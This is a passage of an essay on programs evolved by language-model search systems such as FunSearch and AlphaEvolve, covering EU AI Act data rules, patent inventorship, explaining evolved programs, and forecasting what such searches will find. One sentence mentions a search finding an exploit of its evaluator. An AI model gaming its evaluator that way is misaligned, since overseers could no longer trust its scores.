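The Act's rules on data are also hard to apply to evolved programs. The amended text applies data-quality rules to training, validation and test data if developers train a model, but only to test data if they don't. Developers don't train a seven-line scheduling function in the usual sense, but the workloads that guided the search shaped it much as training data shape a network. If regulators decided that an evolutionary search isn't training and that these workloads aren't test data, the rules wouldn't cover the data that most influenced the program.

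The Act mostly exempts aircraft software from direct regulation. Instead, the European Commission has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

### Patents: who conceived the invention

To be patentable in the US, an invention must not be obvious to a skilled person in the field. The statute says that how someone arrived at the invention does not count against it, so a formula found through a million random trials can qualify as well as one found through sudden insight. Inventors also do not have to know why their invention works, as long as they describe how to make and use it.

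Naming the inventor requires looking at how the invention originated. The US patent office's guidance (USPTO, 2025) confirms that only people can be inventors and that the same legal test applies whether or not they used AI. The test is conception, which courts define as forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Jones Day's *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* (2025) reports that the guidance compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and software.

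It is unclear who conceived Google's scheduling formula. Engineers posed the problem, built the simulator and decided to evolve a scoring function, but the model wrote the function. Someone who only set the goal may not have had a definite idea of the formula. An engineer whose prompt had suggested balancing processor use against memory use would have a better claim. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) advises companies to document what people contributed. The prompts and edits in a lineage could supply that evidence, but the model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of what a person had in mind.

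### Reasons that nobody can supply

Nobody knows why Gemini proposed a particular formula, so a company could reasonably object that a law can't require it to give the reasons. Such a law would mostly produce explanations of doubtful accuracy.

But the company can give its own reasons for using the program. Kroll and colleagues point out that choosing a system nobody can interpret, when an interpretable one was available, is itself a design decision. The people who made that choice can explain and defend it. In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) goes further and argues that algorithms are fundamentally understandable, because people build software for a purpose and can study how it behaves. His argument is too optimistic about explaining why a trained network produced a particular line of code, but more convincing about what a company can find out before it deploys the result.

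The aviation rule makes the company choose between verifying the program, qualifying the tool and keeping the program off the aircraft, so it doesn't require an explanation that nobody can give. A law on credit decisions could similarly require a lender to use only programs whose decisions it can explain. That might reduce performance somewhat, although Google's scheduler and the two-threshold packing rule show that a legible program can be at least as good as a less legible alternative.

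The objection is strongest where the law depends on intent. Suppose an evolved program for screening job applicants marks people down for living far from the office, and this excludes many members of one racial group. US discrimination law covers both rules that treat people differently because of race and some rules that only have unequal effects. Investigators can measure the effects by running the program. If a manager had written the rule, investigators could also look for evidence that the distance requirement was a pretext. With an evolved rule, they can question the people who chose the evaluator and approved the program, but those people may have had no such purpose. If the model had picked up the pattern from biased hiring decisions in its training data, an inquiry into intent would probably miss it. Applicants would then have to rely on the law about unequal effects.

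## Predicting what a search will find next

People who pay for or oversee a search want to know what it is likely to find. Someone about to run FunSearch on cap sets in nine dimensions could try to predict four things: whether the run will beat the best known set, by how many points, with what kind of idea, and with which program. A company deciding whether to pay for the run needs to know its chance of success and the likely gain. An overseer preparing tests would rather know the kind of idea, such as a symmetric construction or an exploit of the evaluator. The exact program is by far the hardest to predict, but hardly anyone needs to know it in advance.

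### What one finished program tells a forecaster

FunSearch produced both c12 and c14 by starting from best fit and rewriting the same function in the same skeleton. c12 is a list of cutoffs, while c14 is a three-line formula that compares neighbouring bins. Someone who had seen only c12, even if they fully understood it, would probably have expected the next program to be another list of cutoffs.

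A finished program is one candidate out of perhaps a million, and the search kept it because it scored well. Its code doesn't show how often the model proposes similar programs, how many other ideas scored almost as well, or whether a better program remains to be found, all of which affect what the next run will produce.

c12 does support a looser prediction. Anyone who knows why it works could guess that a good program for another stream will also avoid leaving gaps that few items can fill, and c14 does avoid them. But this guess relies on knowing which item sizes are common, and a person who knew that could have made the same guess without reading c12.

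The admissible sets make a stronger case for reading programs. After finding the symmetry in one program, the FunSearch team restricted the next search to symmetric sets. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report in their supplement that, for vectors with 15 entries, 10 of them nonzero, FunSearch never found a full set (one with the largest possible number of vectors) until they imposed the symmetry. Understanding one program helped a great deal here, but it helped because people used what they learned to change the next search.

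### Running the same search many times

Suppose someone ran one search a thousand times with the same prompt, evaluator, model and budget, so that only the random draws differed. If 30 runs beat the record, the right forecast for the next run would be a 3% chance of beating it. Studying the 30 winning programs would not improve that forecast, because the next run would depend on its own random draws.

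The FunSearch team did a small version of this experiment.

| Result | Runs that reached it |
|---|---|
| Cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions | 4 of 140 |
| Full symmetric admissible set, 15 entries per vector | 2 of 5 |
| Full admissible set, 12 entries per vector | 3 of 5 |
| Bin-packing program better than first fit and best fit | 10 of 10 |

At the cap set rate, a single run has a 3% chance of finding 512 points, ten runs have a 25% chance, and 100 runs have a 94% chance. The rates from five runs are much less precise, since two successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Even so, FunSearch almost always succeeds on one task and almost always fails on another, so knowing how it works is not enough to forecast whether it will succeed.

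The size of the gain was easy to predict in bin packing. The ten programs used on average 0.44% more bins than a theoretical minimum, give or take 0.11 percentage points, compared with 3.90% for best fit. The kind of idea was predictable for the 12-entry admissible sets. All three runs that found a full set found a symmetric one, although fewer than 1% of full sets are symmetric. If FunSearch had been equally likely to find any full set, the chance of finding three symmetric ones in a row would have been less than one in a million.

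The exact program is harder to predict. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four evolutionary systems on mathematical and programming problems. For 36 moments when a run had found a new best program, they gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The programs it returned nearly always ran, but almost none matched the original. In the median case, they reached 0.76 of the original score.

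Some of that shortfall is expected, since setting a record usually takes some luck. But these replays repeated only one step. Over a whole run, the differences would accumulate, because each new program can enter later prompts.

Saving the random seed (the starting number for the random draws) doesn't solve this if an outside company runs the model. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) describes eight runs of one search with the same seed and starting samples. The scores still differed on 23 of 120 tasks because the provider's model gave different replies. The totals were much steadier, with every run solving 58 to 64 tasks on a strict count. In *ReVEL* (2026), ten repeated bin-packing searches similarly took different paths but ended with programs of nearly the same quality.

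A stable average is less helpful to someone hoping for a record, because a record may depend on one unusual run. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared single runs of three search strategies with the best of 40 runs. The table gives the scores for planning a data broadcast, multiplied by 1,000, and higher scores are better.

| Strategy | Average single run | Best of 40 runs |
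|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

EvoX is the worst choice for a single run and the best for 40 runs. The best way to split a budget between more runs and longer runs also varied with the task, the strategy and the budget size. Oved and colleagues could identify the best split only after doing all the runs, and they call predicting it in advance an open question.

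### The record on 67 problems

A new problem has no earlier runs to count, so a forecaster has to look at how the system did on other problems. The largest public record for AlphaEvolve is the set of 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. According to Quanta Magazine, AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of them and matched it for 36. It fell short on the other eight. With no other information, a forecaster might give a similar problem about a one-in-three chance of a small improvement.

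That figure could be too low or too high. Some of the 36 matched results are already known to be the best possible, so the success rate was higher on problems with room for improvement. But the four mathematicians chose problems whose solutions a computer can score, and they got better at writing prompts with practice. They also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. An engineer writing a first prompt for an unfamiliar scheduling problem would probably succeed less often.

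This record is more useful than most because it includes the failures. One of the four, Terence Tao, told Quanta that AI's successes in mathematics are scattered among many failures that nobody reports. A success rate estimated from announcements alone would therefore be far too high.

The mathematicians also say that AlphaEvolve does well when a problem needs the right combination of standard ideas and nobody has spent the time to find it, and poorly when progress needs a deep new insight. This is hard to use for prediction, because people often don't know which kind of problem they have until somebody solves it. The mathematicians suggest instead using the system's results to classify problems, and labelling a problem "AlphaEvolve-hard" if the system makes no progress on it.

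### Forms that a proposer returns to

To predict the kind of idea a search will find next, it helps to know what the model tends to write when no evaluator is guiding it. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked a model to change a short program, then to change the result, and so on for 300 steps. They kept every valid reply, however good or bad. The programs move a simulated agent around a grid, using a tiny language with commands such as "turn left" and checks such as whether there is a wall ahead.

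They counted structures as well as programs. Two programs have the same structure if they differ only in details, such as one turning left where the other turns right. They ran Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs, producing 150 chains. In 87% of the chains, the model used fewer than 20 structures, so over 93% of its changes in those chains led to a structure it had already used. The median chain used about ten. Some chains eventually alternated between the same two programs.

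A conventional random mutation, which replaces part of a program with a randomly generated piece, produced about 143 structures per chain from the same starting programs, so the tiny language was not the cause.

A forecaster can often guess the structure of the next proposal from the previous ones. It is harder to tell from the prompt how varied the proposals will be. "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to an average of 140 structures, while "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to 1.7. That difference makes sense, but other, similar-looking wordings also gave very different results. When four wordings were each tested 30 times, repeats of the same wording agreed closely, so people can reliably measure a wording's effect even when they can't predict it.

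The experiment has limits. Models have seen far more Python than this toy language. Gurkan and colleagues did not measure what the programs did, and programs with the same structure may behave quite differently. The experiment also did not include selection, and selection might push a model away from its habits.

Pelleriti and colleagues fill part of this gap with recorded runs that used Python and C++ and had evaluators. In the median run, about 30% of the lines a model added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. This share rose over the course of 118 of the 121 runs. The tendency to return to old material therefore extends beyond toy languages and searches without selection.

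Their data also suggest that the usual next step is easier to predict than the important one. The most common kind of edit adjusted numbers. Edits that added an outside software library were rare, but their odds of raising the score were about 3.6 times as high. That figure is uncertain because a language model sorted the edits into types and did worst at recognising this type. OpenEvolve's switch to a standard optimisation routine for packing circles looks like an edit of this kind.

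### Runs that keep improving

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, looked for signs of a successful run. They ran 15 models in the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, including route planning, equation fitting and bin packing. For each task, every model started from the same candidates and had 30 generations to improve them. The table gives average scores for four of the models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

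| Model | Best of a few single attempts | After one generation | After 30 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 46.5 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8 | 56.9 | 75.3 |
| Mistral 24B | 42.8 | 51.0 | 81.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18.0 | 45.8 | 59.3 |

GPT-4o was the best of the 15 models at single attempts, and DeepSeek-V3 was the best after one generation, but Mistral 24B finished ahead of both. Ability at single attempts still helped predict the final score, as GPT-3.5 Turbo's results suggest, but it left much of the variation unexplained.

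How often a run beat its own best score so far explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as single-attempt ability did. Novelty, measured by how far each candidate was from all earlier ones, explained almost none of it.

This is weaker as a forecast than it sounds. A run's final score is its starting score plus all its improvements, so runs that improve often tend to finish high almost by definition, and nobody can count all the improvements until the run is over.

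The mixing experiment is stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues paired models that were about equally good at single attempts but not at improving on the candidates in their prompts. As they increased the weaker improver's share of the proposals, results got steadily worse in route planning and bin packing, and less consistently worse in a prompt-writing task. This suggests that the ability to make small improvements belongs to the proposer and its settings, so people could measure it in a short trial before a long run. Zhang and colleagues did not test such forecasts, but they did find that novel candidates were more likely to lead to an improvement in the next generation when the current candidates were close together.

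These results show that a model that repeats itself won't necessarily search badly, despite what the toy-language experiment might suggest. Without an evaluator, a model circles around whatever it happened to write, but an evaluator lets it stay close to the best candidates found so far and keep improving them. A low count of different structures may therefore mean either that a run is failing or that it is making steady progress.

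All 15 models are older than those people now use for this work, and each had only two runs per task. Given how much the broadcast-planning results changed between one run and 40, the order of the models in the table may not be reliable. Every run used the same loop, so a different way of choosing parents might favour different models.

On mathematical problems, it takes little computation to estimate how much a run can still gain. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and adjusted the numbers in them with a standard optimiser, using only 24 tests per program. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared, the adjusted program matched or beat the run's final best score. A forecaster could do the same calculation halfway through a run without predicting individual proposals, but it would not predict a new structure that changed what was possible.

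### The search space as a ceiling

Gideoni and colleagues, who ran the agent-scaffold experiment described earlier, also compared search methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. They gave ShinkaEvolve and two much simpler methods $20 each per problem. The first simple method, independent sampling, sends Gemini 2.5 Pro the same prompt up to 2,000 times and keeps the best program. The second, sequential sampling, works in batches and adds to each prompt three working programs chosen at random from the previous batch, regardless of score.

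Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The table shows four of the problems. Lower scores are better for the uncertainty inequality.

| Problem | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Packing 26 circles | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |
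| Spreading 11 points in a triangle | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |

AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert advice. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so another run might have changed some of the comparisons. But a broader test had a similar result. Gupta and colleagues, cited in *AgentDiscover* (2026), compared 30 fixed search strategies with equal budgets and found that none was reliably better than a simple baseline.

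If so, knowing in detail how a system picks parents and builds prompts is little help in predicting how well it will do. FunSearch is one exception. When its team removed evolution and gave the model only the starting prompt, none of five runs found the full 15-entry set, and the best sets they found were much smaller. This may be because FunSearch's older model rarely wrote a good program at the first attempt, so the search depended more on building on earlier ones.

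The wording of the task can matter more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles contains expert hints, such as that the circles should vary in size and that the optimisation routine is critical. It reached its best known packing in three runs out of three with those hints, but in only one out of three with a minimal prompt. With so few runs, chance would produce a gap this large in the hints' favour about one time in five. The same hints made both simple methods do slightly worse. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints are meant to correct mistakes ShinkaEvolve tends to make.

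A fact about the answer can help even more. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes a search for small Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a collection of points in a q × q grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the collection. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of $q \log q$ points of the grid. The mathematicians then told it that leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ points was possible, without explaining how, and it immediately began to find sets that left out a number of that order. For q = 10,201, $q \log q$ is about 94,000 and $q^{3/2}$ is about a million.

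Changing the search space can raise the limit on what any method can find. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform. Each must stop being negative beyond some distance from zero, and the aim is to make the product of the two distances as small as possible. AlphaEvolve and the other three methods considered only functions of the form

$$f(x) = e^{-\pi x^2}\sum_{n=0}^{3} \alpha_n H_{4n}\!\left(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x\right)$$

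where the $H_{4n}$ are fixed polynomials and the search chooses the coefficients $\alpha_n$. The best earlier result was 0.3523, and every method improved it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then extended the sum from n = 3 to n = 7 and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods now reached 0.3482. The new formulation gained about 20 times as much as the search had gained within the old one.

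Neither kind of legibility would have let anyone predict that. A person could understand the best four-coefficient function perfectly, and exactly how the search had found it, and still not know what eight coefficients would allow. Someone who looked at the search space could at least see that it left out most possible functions.

Simple arithmetic can sometimes show what a search won't find. In another test, Gideoni and colleagues capped the radius of each circle in the packing problem at 0.1. The radii of 26 such circles can add up to at most 2.6, so it was predictable before the run that no method would reach the usual 2.635. All three methods stopped at 2.514.

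The ceiling is rarely so easy to calculate, but comparing the results of different methods can suggest where it is. When several methods stop at the same number, as they did on the uncertainty inequality, they have probably reached the limit of the search space, and a longer run is unlikely to help. On the touching-spheres problem, other methods stopped at 402 and 438, far below AlphaEvolve's 593, so there was room to improve.

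A ceiling can rule out a discovery but can't guarantee one. The 512-point cap set was within reach in all 140 FunSearch runs, but only four found it. A good forecast therefore needs to account for both what the search space makes possible and how often earlier runs found it.

Reading an old program is also most likely to help the next search by informing the choice of search space, as it did with the symmetric admissible sets. The FunSearch supplement shows how much this choice matters. When the team removed the skeleton and had the model write the whole ordered list of vectors, no run found the full set. With the skeleton in place, even random mutations did better than the team had expected, but still far worse than the language model.

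### What knowledge of the mechanism could add

People make all of these forecasts by counting results, comparing programs or inspecting the problem, without using knowledge of what happens inside the network. Understanding that mechanism would be most useful where those other kinds of evidence are scarce.

If a prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing an idea, a researcher would need about 30,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. A researcher who understood the network might be able to tell much sooner whether the model could combine two particular techniques. This understanding might also reveal which of two similar instructions would lead to varied programs, which Gurkan and colleagues could find out only by trying both. It could also help on new problems, for which nobody has any results to count.

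Even someone who understood the mechanism perfectly could not predict the exact program a search would find. In the mathematical runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the winning program was typically six steps from the starting one. If the model had a 1 in 10 chance of writing the same program again at each step, the whole chain would recur about once in a million runs, even if the system always picked the same parents. Their replays suggest the real chance at each step is far lower.

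Understanding the model also wouldn't settle whether a record can be beaten, because that depends partly on whether a better solution exists, which is a property of the problem rather than the model. A researcher might learn from a model's weights that it is likely to propose a symmetric cap set, but someone would still have to build one and count its points to find out whether a symmetric set can beat the record.

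### When the proposer changes

A forecast based on past runs assumes that the next run will use the same model. That assumption fails whenever Google changes AlphaEvolve's default proposer.

Gurkan and colleagues repeated their chains with seven models. In 300 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with the same structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on produced up to 301 programs with 225 structures. Ranked by variety, the models stayed in much the same order under each of four instructions, so variety seems to be a lasting trait of each model. The exact numbers are uncertain because there was only one chain for each model and instruction, but a forecast of variety based on one of these two models would have been useless for the other.

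General lessons about models can go out of date. AlphaEvolve benefits from stronger language models, but FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones, so a forecaster in 2023 might have wrongly concluded that better models would not improve this kind of search. On a fairly simple problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one and still beat the best published result for a few dollars, but on the Nikodym problem it never found the most elaborate constructions. The mathematicians also saw runs with only expensive models do worse than runs that included some cheaper ones, perhaps because the weaker models added variety.

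Some forecasts hold up better than others when the model changes. When the FunSearch team replaced Codey with the open model StarCoder, none of five runs found the full 15-entry set, compared with two of five with Codey. StarCoder's sets were still large enough to improve on the previous lower bound for the cap set capacity. The prediction that FunSearch would beat the old result therefore held for both models, although the prediction that it would find a full set may not have.

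The limit set by the search space should carry over best to other models, because it doesn't depend on which model writes the programs. When Gideoni and colleagues ran OpenEvolve with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini instead of Gemini, it also stopped at 0.3521 on the original uncertainty inequality.

After switching models, people can repeat a few short runs on problems where they know how the old model did, and correct their forecasts before starting an expensive run. This will be harder with systems like *AgentDiscover*, in which the model also decides how to conduct the search, because changing the model can also change the search strategy. In all the mathematical experiments above, people still wrote the formulation, and the most dependable forecasts rely on the limit it places on the results. A model that could also rewrite the formulation, as Gideoni and colleagues did when they added four coefficients,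 would remove that limit.
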